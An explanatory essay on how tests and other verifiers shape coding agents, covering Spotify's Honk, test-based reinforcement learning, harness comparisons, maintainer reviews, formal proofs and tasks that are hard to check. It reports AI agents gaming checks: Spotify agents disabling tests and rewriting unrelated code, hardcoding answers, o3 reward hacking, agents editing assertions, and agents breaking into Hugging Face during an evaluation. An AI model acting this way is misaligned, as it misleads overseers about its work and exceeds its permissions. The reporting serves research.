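Carlini's agents were building something new that nobody depended on, whereas Spotify, the music streaming company, uses agents to change thousands of programs already in service. Spotify had long used ordinary scripts to make the same change across many programs. Its *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) attributes about half of the company's pull requests since mid-2024 to that system. According to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), the scripts cut the time for a migration from nearly a year to under a week for 70% of the programs. Spotify built an agent called Honk to handle the other 30%, which contained too many special cases for the scripts.

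Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* explains how Honk checks its work. The agent has a general verification tool, and the harness chooses which checks to run based on the files it finds. For example, if a project contains a configuration file for Maven, a tool for building Java programs, the harness runs the Maven check. The agent receives only the most relevant error messages, or a very short note if everything passed. When the agent tries to finish, the harness runs all the relevant checks again and does not open a pull request if any check fails.

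Some early agents went beyond their instructions, for example by rewriting unrelated code or disabling unreliable tests. Spotify therefore added a judge model that compared each change with the original instructions. The judge rejected about a quarter of several thousand sessions, and the agent corrected its work in half of those. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so nobody knew how many rejections were right. InfoQ reports that Spotify eventually removed the judge because it had blocked valid changes and because, as models improved, verification steps in the agent's instructions were enough.

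By March 2026, Spotify was merging 1,000 of Honk's pull requests every 10 days. Half a year earlier, it took three months to merge that many. By March, employees could also start Honk from a chat message, so some of this growth reflects wider use rather than a higher success rate.

One of Spotify's migrations fits the verifier hypothesis badly. A later part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes moving about 1,800 data pipelines, programs that process data in stages, to new datasets. Pipelines built with a framework called Scio had tests, but the pipelines varied so much between teams that the engineers could not write adequate instructions and stopped trying to use Honk on them. Pipelines in two other frameworks rarely had tests but were much more alike, and there Honk produced 240 pull requests, which the pipelines' owners tested by hand. So uniform code did more than automatic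 tests to make the agent usable, though only because people could check the changes. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* also reports that agents do measurably worse in the company's more fragmented code, but gives no figures.

### The same tests as a training reward

When tests supply the reward for training a model, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A training program repeats four steps:

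1. The model attempts the same task many times, each time in a fresh sandbox.
2. The task's tests run on each result. An attempt that passes earns a reward of 1, and one that fails earns 0.
3. The program compares each reward with the average for that task.
4. It adjusts the model so that the choices made in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

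The comparison with the average is the main idea of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that *CodeMidas* (2026) used with rewards from tests. In its simplest form, the signal for attempt i in a group of G attempts is:

```
Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G
```

Here r is the reward. The usual version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 16 of 64 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, every attempt gets zero, so the model learns nothing from the task.

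*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes how Nvidia trained a model on batches of 16 tasks, with 64 attempts at each task. An attempt could last 200 turns, so a single batch could take more than 200,000 model calls. The team first ran the model on every task 16 times, then removed the tasks that the model always solved and 90% of those that it never solved.

An all-or-nothing reward works poorly when tasks are far too hard for the model. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, a group of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of containing at least one success. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a failed attempt to train a model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks with such a reward, and lists the sparse reward as one of the difficulties. Larger projects have succeeded. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), DeepSWE was rewarded only for verified completion and achieved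 leading results among open models, and Qwen3-Coder trained in 20,000 environments in parallel.

Training on this scale needs many tasks, which can be made from public records of software fixes. A program can restore a project to its state just before a fix, show the model the description of the problem and reward it for passing the tests that came with the fix. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built 807,693 environments from GitHub pull requests.

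However, turning old fixes into tasks takes a lot of work. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that only a small fraction of real changes are suitable, and kept those that improved the test results without breaking anything else. The project also has to run again, often years later and with outdated components. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes improvements that raised the success rate of rebuilding such environments from 16.5% to 57.2%.

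Using a verifier in training improves the model itself, while using one during a task improves only that run. The history of coding agents roughly follows this division. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) describes early projects that improved the harness around a fixed model, and several later ones that kept the harness fixed and trained the model.

The distinction matters for the verifier hypothesis because improving a single run requires a verifier during that run, but a model improved by training keeps what it has learned even when no verifier is available. SWE-bench tests some of this learning because the agent never sees the tests that decide its score, though it can run the project's existing tests and write its own.

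### How much does the harness add?

Carlini used the compiler project to test successive models. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 was the first to produce one that could. This suggests that the model mattered a great deal, but Carlini does not say whether the harness stayed the same.

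Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared the two influences on a larger scale. They analysed 9,374 recorded runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified by 19 agents, built from 8 harnesses and 14 models. With the SWE-agent harness, the best of six models scored 51.5 percentage points higher than the worst. With OpenHands, the gap across six models was 31.5 points.

Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that success depends mainly on the model and that the harness matters less with each generation. OpenHands solved 19.4 points more than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 3.8 points more with Claude 4 Sonnet. With Claude Opus 4.5, OpenHands and another harness, Sonar, were 0.9 points apart.

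The trend in their data is less smooth than it sounds. A third harness, EPAM-AI, solved 76.8% of the tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet, 10.2 points more than SWE-agent did with the same model. The models also span several generations, from Claude 3 Opus (15.1% in SWE-agent) to Claude 4 Sonnet (66.6%), so replacing one current model with another would usually change the score much less.

Agents with the same model also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The two agents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same outcome on 71% of tasks, and the two with Opus 4.5 on 93%. Agreement rose partly because two agents that both solve most tasks will often agree by chance. At their actual scores, chance alone would give about 49% agreement for the Sonnet pair and 67% for the Opus pair.

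Each of the 19 agents attempted each task only once, so differences between harnesses could be partly luck. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, controlled for this by rerunning the same model in the same harness. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that people had rated hardest. No harness was consistently best. In the median comparison, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as a rerun, while switching the model changed 26%.

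Some combinations of model and harness did stand out. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than its rivals on 445 other tasks, apparently in part because it did not let the model continue a reply that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. A developer who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would misjudge how it performs with the other.

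The choice of harness often affected cost more than success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference on the hard tasks was under 10%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the amount of text models processed per solved task varied by a factor of about 40, while success rates differed by at most 8 points. Some of the variation in text processed may come from different ways of counting it.

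Dan and colleagues also ran each of their three models in three harnesses. They attributed 32% of the variation in outcomes to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the harness. Most of the rest was variation from one run to the next. The model's share was small partly because the benchmark had become easy, with every combination of model and harness solving between 84% and 98% of the tasks.

The harness matters more when the model's context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), less than a tenth of what Nvidia allowed in training. A version of the harness that shortened old tool results and reacted when work stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

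Training can also make a model depend on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on examples from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another, so some of a model's apparent ability may be familiarity with its tools.

These comparisons show little about the value of tests, because nearly all of the harnesses let the model run them. In a smaller but more direct check, Liu and Han removed Claude Code's command line, which its agents usually use to run tests. Claude Opus 5 still came within one task of its normal 35 or 36 out of 45, though with so few tasks, the check could miss a real loss of several points. Mehtiyev and Assunção similarly found that ByteDance's Doubao model in the Trae harness solved 78.5% of its tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on validation. Across the 19 agents they studied, however, those that validated more tended to solve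 more (a correlation of 0.50).

The evidence is thin, but it suggests that a strong model can solve many ordinary software problems without checking its work along the way. This weakens the claim that agent loops need a good verifier during the task to work well. However, the same models might never have become so capable without tests in their training.

### Other reasons for software's lead

Much of the agents' success that seems to come from tests may come from abundant training data. Lattner saw LLVM's design throughout the agents' C compiler and concluded that the model had been trained on the code of both LLVM and GCC. In his view, Claude had effectively translated large parts of them into Rust, the language of the new compiler. Cutting off internet access could not prevent that. He does not consider it cheating, since he learned from GCC himself, but it makes the experiment weaker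 evidence of what a loop with good tests can do on an unfamiliar problem.

Less common programming languages help separate the two explanations because they have compilers and tests but little public code. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) reports that models perform sharply worse in these languages than in Python or Java, which suggests that checks alone don't explain software's lead.

Dafny is a more extreme case. This programming language has a built-in verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its written specification, and such a proof is a much stronger guarantee than passing tests. *AxDafny* (2026) reports a GitHub search that found about 120,000 Dafny files and 400 million Python files. The AxDafny agent, which uses the verifier's feedback to repair its work, completed 92.7% of the tasks in a benchmark that supplied the program and specification and left out only the hints needed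 for the proof. When it had to write whole programs, it did much better than single attempts by GPT-5.5, but the hard problems remained far from solved. A strong verifier evidently makes up for some of the shortage of training data, but it is hard to say how much, because writing a program with its proof is harder than writing the program alone.

The two explanations are also hard to separate because a verifier can create training data. *Selective Left-Shift* had models repair their programs using compiler and test feedback, then trained on the results, which supplied examples missing from the public record. Conversely, a public record of good work can replace a verifier in training. CodeMidas describes an earlier project, SWE-RL, that ran no tests and instead rewarded a model for writing fixes similar to the human ones.

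Developers also build tools for themselves. A programmer who works on a coding agent can use it all day, recognise bad output immediately and change the harness the same afternoon. Someone building an agent for accountants has to find accountants and wait for their feedback. Spotify's *Let's Talk Agentic Development* attributes Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to the company's habit of using its own products.

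This is an anecdote, and it explains why coding products came first better than it explains why models do so well on hidden tests. It does lead to a different prediction from the verifier hypothesis, which holds that software's lead depends on its verifiers and so implies that agents should keep lagging in fields without a good automatic check. If software merely had a head start, agents should catch up even in those fields as developers bring in experts and collect examples of their work.

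## What do passing tests fail to show?

A passing test shows that code gives the expected result in a case someone thought to test. Suppose the owner of the web shop asks for free shipping on orders over $50. A developer writes three tests, which check that shipping costs $5 on orders of $30 and $50 and is free on an order of $80. An agent writes a function that compares the basket's price before any discount with $50, and all three tests pass. Then a customer fills a basket worth $60, uses a 20% discount code, pays $48 and still gets free shipping. The owner meant the price after discounts, but none of the tests included a discount, so the loop could not reveal the mistake.

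A specification describes what a program should do with every possible input. Here it would cover every combination of basket and discount code, but the developer tested only three. A fourth test could include a discount, but only if the developer thought of discounts, and the same is true of gift cards and returned items. The owner's request was also ambiguous, and the developer chose one meaning without noticing.

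### Test scores and human reviewers

METR has twice measured how much test-passing code people would accept. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent passed hidden tests from the people who had originally done the work 38% of the time.

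METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. Only one of the four had a fault in its main function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and three broke the project's rules on formatting or types. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a pull request that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took.

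Four pull requests are a very small sample, and both projects have higher standards than many others. But poor documentation and formatting were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed them. METR points out that models trained with test results as the reward might be better at whatever tests can measure. A simpler explanation is that nobody had given the agent detailed instructions about these projects' conventions.

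The second study was larger and used real maintainers as reviewers. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for 95 tasks. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and included GPT-5.

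The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. METR divided the models' scores by this figure, so a model whose fixes the maintainers would merge 34% of the time scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, and the unadjusted scores were 35 points lower.

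The reviewers rejected fixes for three main reasons. Some fixes did not solve the reported problem, and others solved it but broke something else. The tests had wrongly passed both kinds. The third reason was poor code quality, such as code that was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to measure. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's fixes hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but they rejected many more of them for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality, and GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of Anthropic's models.

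Estimates of how long a task an agent can handle also depend on the verifier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 50 minutes when tests judged its work, but only one that takes about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both numbers are rough because the benchmark contains few very short or very long tasks.

METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each agent submitted its work once, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and revise. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. The models are now more than a year old, and the study provides little evidence about whether newer ones have closed the gap. Maintainers' acceptance rates seemed to rise more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models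 that were the best of their time.

Human review is a noisy standard too. These maintainers rejected almost a third of the fixes that their own projects had merged. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that the tests in a pull request often check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that is just as good. METR found this in only one of 27 tasks, though it had not chosen them at random. Epoch AI, the research group whose agent runs METR used, now labels the benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

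These results weaken the argument that agents spread in programming because software has an automatic check that is rarely wrong. Programmers adopted coding agents in 2025, when maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests. Either agents can be useful with a mediocre automatic check, or people were making up for its faults by reviewing the code. Spotify's experience with untested data pipelines, whose owners checked the agent's changes by hand, points to the second explanation.

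### Reward hacking

The shop's three tests would also accept a function that contained only the three expected answers. Writing such a function would be reward hacking, which means satisfying a check without doing the task the check was meant to measure. An agent can also reward hack by weakening a test or finding the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look. In several runs of METR's 2025 study, the agent found the original human fix on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs.

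Reward hacking does more damage in training than in a single task, because a shortcut that passes the tests earns the same reward as a genuine solution, and training reinforces both. The shortcut may also be easier to learn, since hardcoding a few answers takes less work than writing a function that computes them.

It is hard to measure how often agents cheat on tests, because a passing score looks the same whether or not they did. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) addressed this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version based on SWE-bench. This figure is weak evidence of how often the model cheats when an honest solution exists, since these tasks had none.

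On tasks that did have honest solutions, the rate of cheating depended heavily on the setting. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had hacked the reward in about 30% of 128 runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of 1,087 runs on a broader set. METR suspected that the rates differed because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the first set. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

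Harness permissions can block some shortcuts. In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim, 2026), agents prepared functions from two widely used C projects, curl and libuv, for an automatic bug-finding tool. The tool looked for violations of assertions, conditions the developers had written into the code and expected always to hold. Some agents tried to edit the assertions but could not, because the harness let them write only to a separate folder. Such a restriction prevents agents from altering a check, but it does not fix gaps in what the check covers.

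### Tests that agents write for themselves

When nobody has supplied tests, an agent has to devise its own. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable such tests are on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents solve through a command line. The researchers ran ten models in the same harness and used other language models to identify the moment in each run when the agent first had a complete solution. They then recreated that moment in a fresh environment, ran the benchmark's official tests, and compared the results with the agent's own assessment of its work.

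The agents checked their first solution in 99.5% of runs. When a check reported an error, there really was one 93% of the time. But the agents detected only 61% of wrong solutions, and only 52% of the solutions that passed their checks were right.

The averages imply that about 31 of every 100 first solutions were right. Of the 69 wrong ones, the agents' checks caught about 42 and missed 27. They also passed 28 of the 31 right ones, so nearly half of the solutions that passed were wrong. On easier work, where 80% of first solutions were right, about 90% of those that passed the same checks would be right.

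The agents repaired just 49% of the errors they had detected. Even so, the share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first solution and the last. An agent can evidently gain a lot from a check that misses four errors in ten, provided that the check seldom raises false alarms and the first drafts are poor. Models with higher repair rates also had higher final scores, with a correlation of 0.98, which is unsurprising because successful repairs count directly towards the final score.

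Luo and colleagues also found a way to train agents to check their work better. They had a small Qwen3.5 model produce a first solution, then had a stronger model, GLM-5.2, check and repair it. They kept the runs that succeeded and trained the small model to imitate only the stronger model's part. This raised the share of solved tasks by 10 to 17 percentage points for three sizes of Qwen3.5.

The more common method, in which the small model imitates the stronger model's work from start to finish, gained 4 to 9 points less. It also made the small models markedly worse on SWE-bench Verified, which the new method largely avoided. The researchers think this is because a model needs practice at finding the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, and a stronger model's drafts contain different ones. The training still used the official tests to select successful runs.

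### Testing more than examples

An agent that misunderstands a request will often build the same misunderstanding into its tests. In the web shop, it would test baskets just above and just below $50 and never try a discount. *Agentic Verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends several kinds of test that depend less on the agent's choice of examples.

In property-based testing, a developer states a rule that must always hold, and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to try to break it. For the shop, the rule could be that an order never ships free if the customer pays $50 or less. The tool would soon find a violation if it combined random baskets with random discount codes. It would then simplify the failing case, perhaps to one $51 item with a 2% discount, so the agent could see the cause.

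Many rules of this kind apply to almost any program. For example, decoding an encoded value should return the original, and sorting a list should not change how many items it has. The shop's rule is different because whoever writes it must first know which price counts. With property-based testing, the developer would not have had to think of discounts, as long as the tool's inputs included them, but the owner still had to supply the rule.

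A reference program can remove even that need. When an agent rewrites an existing system, the harness can run the old and new versions on the same random inputs and report any difference. The old version supplies the expected answer, as GCC did for the agents' C compiler. But this method also treats the old version's bugs as correct behaviour, and it can't check new features, because the old version doesn't have them.

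Osmani's first choice is the end-to-end test, which uses the finished program as a customer would, for example by adding an item to the basket, checking out and looking for the confirmation. Tests of small pieces can all pass while the feature is broken. End-to-end tests catch such failures, but they run more slowly and sometimes fail when nothing is wrong with the program. He therefore suggests a few that cover the most important actions.

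### Formal proof

Thousands of generated inputs still leave countless others untested, but a formal proof can cover all of them. Someone writes the specification in a mathematical language, the agent writes a proof that the program satisfies it, and a small program called a proof checker examines every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. This process almost never accepts a program that violates the specification as written.

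Writing proofs used to take too much work for most software to be formally verified. Specialists spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data into a library to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Proving such a specification establishes that no input below a certain size can crash the library, whereas a passing fuzz test covers only the inputs it tried.

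EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for each of 239 fuzz tests, that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. In one example from OpenNET, the proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions takes about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. No person could review that much text, but the proof checker can, so people need to review only the specification and the assumptions behind it.

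Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a security flaw in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. It had to fix some libraries before it could prove anything about them.

However, the absence of crashes is a very weak specification, and the proofs leave a lot open:

- They do not show that a library's output is right. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file could still satisfy them.
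- They cover only the parts of each library that the fuzz tests reach.
- They assume that the program runs a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time.
- They apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors and rely on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. If the model is wrong, the real program may still crash.

Two proofs have already eased some of these limits. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering the complete run of a Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, but this proof covers only one program.

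The free-shipping mistake is a logic bug, which means the program runs without trouble but breaks an unwritten rule about what it should do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. The paper tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

#### What was proved?

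A proof checker can accept a program that doesn't do its job if the program's specification is too weak. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result is not negative. A function that always returns 0 meets that specification, even though the correct result for a list containing 5, 3 and 7 is 7.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in programs written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They used an earlier team's method with Claude Opus 4.7 to generate solutions to simple programming exercises, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of them. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no condition on their result. For these, the verifier had confirmed other properties, such as that the program would eventually stop. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to a separate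 specification.

The other 98% were not necessarily wrong. The earlier method's prompt contained an example without any such condition, so the model was following its instructions, and a program can be right without a proof. But the result shows that a rate of "verified" programs can mean little on its own. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that always ties the proof to a specification. On two sets of Rust programming exercises, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests, most likely because the model had written a specification that did not match the exercise.

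Bugs can also occur in parts of a system that the proofs leave out. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the company behind the formally verified cryptography library libcrux, describes a bug in one of the library's internal components that made it produce wrong results. The company accurately attributed the bug to that component, but the bug could still corrupt users' data. The Ethereum Foundation's Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, similarly had to explain which parts of a system its published proofs covered after a bug came to light.

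Tests can help connect a proof to the real program. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 5.5 copied functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into the proof language Lean. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent had to approve the result. The project has completed 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, and produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the reports describe ways ordinary Python code can crash CPython or corrupt its memory.

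When agents write the proofs, people have to spend more of their effort deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by two people who work at a verification company, says that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. The projects that went furthest could take these largely from existing material: fuzz tests for the 123 libraries, a published standard for zlib, and CPython's own code. The shop had no such material to show which price counted for free shipping, and nobody had asked the owner, who knew.

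## Why is other work harder to check automatically?

In the web shop, asking the owner one question would have made the missing test easy to write. Many tasks outside software have no such test even after everyone involved has said what they want.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, described what makes a task easy to check in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Asymmetry of verification is the difference between the effort of checking a solution and the effort of producing it. A sudoku puzzle, for example, takes a long time to solve but very little to check. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions:

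1. Agreed truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks at once: a large number of solutions can go through the check in parallel.
4. Low noise: the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. Graded scores: the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Graded scores help most with tasks that a model almost never completes, because they can still reward the attempt that came closest.

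Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so we can't tell from the benchmarks how much difference easy checking made. The "law" is better read as a rule of thumb, since Wei doesn't measure how verifiable a task is or how easily a model learns it.

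### Training an agent and running one

Wei's claim is about training, but an agent at work may no longer have the check used to train it. In competition maths, a training program compares the model's answers with an answer key. Yegon Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that without the key, checking an answer becomes almost as hard as solving the problem.

A bank could train a model on old loan applications, because it knows which customers repaid. It must wait years to learn whether a new applicant will repay. Late results are therefore less of an obstacle in training than in checking new decisions, if someone kept records. Even then, the records have gaps, because the bank never learned whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

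Other tasks can be checked automatically while the agent works but offer little to train on. For example, a program can measure exactly how good a solution to one geometry puzzle is, so a system such as Google's AlphaEvolve can try many solutions even if there are no similar puzzles to train on.

The speed of a check also matters more in training. A ten-minute check would be a nuisance in a single run. But Nvidia trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 on batches of 1,024 attempts, and checking one batch an attempt at a time would take about a week.

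### Five tasks compared

An accountant who reconciles a spreadsheet compares two records of the same transactions, such as a company's ledger and its bank statement, and explains every difference. On Wei's conditions, this task typically does much better than a legal memo or a marketing plan:

| | Agreed truth | Speed | Many at once | Low noise | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Usually | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Fairly, but tests miss some faults | Share of tests passed |
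| Spreadsheet reconciliation | Usually | Seconds | Yes | Fairly, but errors can cancel out | Size of the unexplained difference |
| Legal memo | Partly, since good lawyers disagree | Hours of a lawyer's time | Only with many lawyers | Varies with the reviewer | Rough grades |
| Marketing plan | On the goal, less on the plan | Months | A few trial campaigns | No, since sales depend on much else | Sales |
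| Drug candidate | Largely | Years | Few, since each trial needs patients | Fairly, in a large trial | Size of the benefit |

Like the bug fix, the reconciliation can pass an automatic check even when the work is wrong. If the ledger and the bank statement differ by $250, an agent could enter a $250 "adjustment" to remove the difference. It could also record a payment under the wrong customer, which wouldn't change the total.

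A new drug and a legal memo are hard to check for almost opposite reasons. Doctors largely agree on what a good drug should do, and a trial can measure it, but the trial takes years. A lawyer can judge a memo within an afternoon, but a colleague may judge it differently. Faster checks would greatly speed up drug development but do little to resolve disagreements between lawyers.

### What gets in the way

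#### Results that arrive late

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The company's chief executive said that AI helps it get from nothing to a candidate drug in 9 to 18 months, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

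Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before a request for approval. The plan calls for 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. Proffitt reports that the company expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028, see initial results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030. Between the announcement and those initial results, a coding agent with a one-minute test suite could test about 1.7 million edits.

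Earlier signals are less certain. Insilico Medicine reported that in a smaller trial, patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. An agent could learn from such a signal much sooner, but it is useful only if it predicts how patients do later. The Phase 3 trial is necessary because nobody can be sure that it does.

#### Standards that nobody has written down

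Experts often recognise good work by standards that they can't fully explain. In *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, Vivek Haldar argues that this is the main difference between programming and other specialised fields. Programmers have published their code, testing practices, code reviews and accounts of what went wrong. In other fields, he writes, much of the knowledge stays in the heads of professionals, who notice subtle patterns and remember similar cases.

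The difference between software and other work is one of degree, since the maintainers in METR's study also rejected working code for ignoring their projects' conventions. Within one field, tasks with the same name can also differ greatly in how easy they are to check. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, had language models rate how well 17,951 tasks from a US database of occupations suit training by reinforcement learning. In their example, "prepare reports", a statistical assistant formats tables of numbers, which a program can check. A chief sustainability officer has to combine qualitative evidence with the views of the people involved, and the report's quality depends largely on that judgement.

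#### Facts outside the files

The $250 gap in the accounts might be a cash refund that a shop assistant remembers but never recorded. An agent could compare the ledger and the bank statement without error and still not find the cause. A verifier that reads the same two files can confirm that the gap exists, but it can't check whether a proposed explanation is true, however many times it runs. Someone has to ask the shop assistant, and the agent first has to realise that a person might know the cause.

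#### Actions that cannot be undone

Wei's conditions don't include whether anyone can reverse a mistake. A bank's system can confirm within a second that $5,000 has gone to the wrong account. That check is fast and exact, but the money has already moved. The usual argument for letting an agent try repeatedly depends on a rejected attempt leaving the agent where it started. That is no longer true after a payment, an email to a client or a court filing.

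Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research on agents published through August 2026. They found stronger evidence that agents can act in more kinds of settings than evidence that anyone can independently check the results or recover from mistakes. Some of the evidence on checking and recovery came only from settings that researchers could reset. Zhu and Cai also suggest that a narrow coding agent with tests and version control may be easier to verify than a more capable general agent that clicks through an online account.

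A harness can allow a check before an action takes effect, for example by saving an email as a draft until a person approves it, or by trying an entry in a simulated copy of an accounting system first. Checks like these work well for catching a mistyped amount, but they work badly for anything that depends on how the client will react.

#### Errors of omission

A legal memo may quote ten court rulings accurately but leave out an eleventh that overturned them. A program could confirm that all ten rulings exist and that every quotation matches, but it would miss the omission because it checks only the rulings the memo cites. To find the missing ruling, a reviewer has to search for relevant rulings, which is a large part of the original work.

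*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this difficulty by asking language models to review lists of acceptable answers that contained planted errors. The models found wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. In a comparison that subtracted false alarms, they detected about 30% of the wrongly included answers and 9% of the missing ones, and the second figure could be due to chance.

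The team also examined a system in real use, with 43,227 scored items, for which models had written the answer keys. In those keys, missing answers outnumbered wrong ones ten to one, though a model judged which answers were missing. A reviewer who only removed doubtful entries would make the keys even less complete.

### Is checking easier than doing?

These obstacles conflict with the common assumption that judging work takes less effort than producing it. The main argument for that assumption is that producing a solution requires a search and checking one doesn't. Anyone with a reliable check can, in principle, find a solution by trying candidates until one passes, so *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference in effort to the search. For creative work, where the check is only an approximate judgement, the paper adds that using it to choose among candidates improves the average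 result but doesn't guarantee a correct one.

Computer scientists have a formal version of this argument. NP is roughly the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly. Most researchers believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, checking is much easier than solving for those problems. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this is not evidence that most real work is much easier to check than to do.

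People find it easier to pick a name from a list than to recall it, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a similar gap in language models. This helps a model check facts it has learned, but not facts that were never in its training data, such as the shop assistant's refund.

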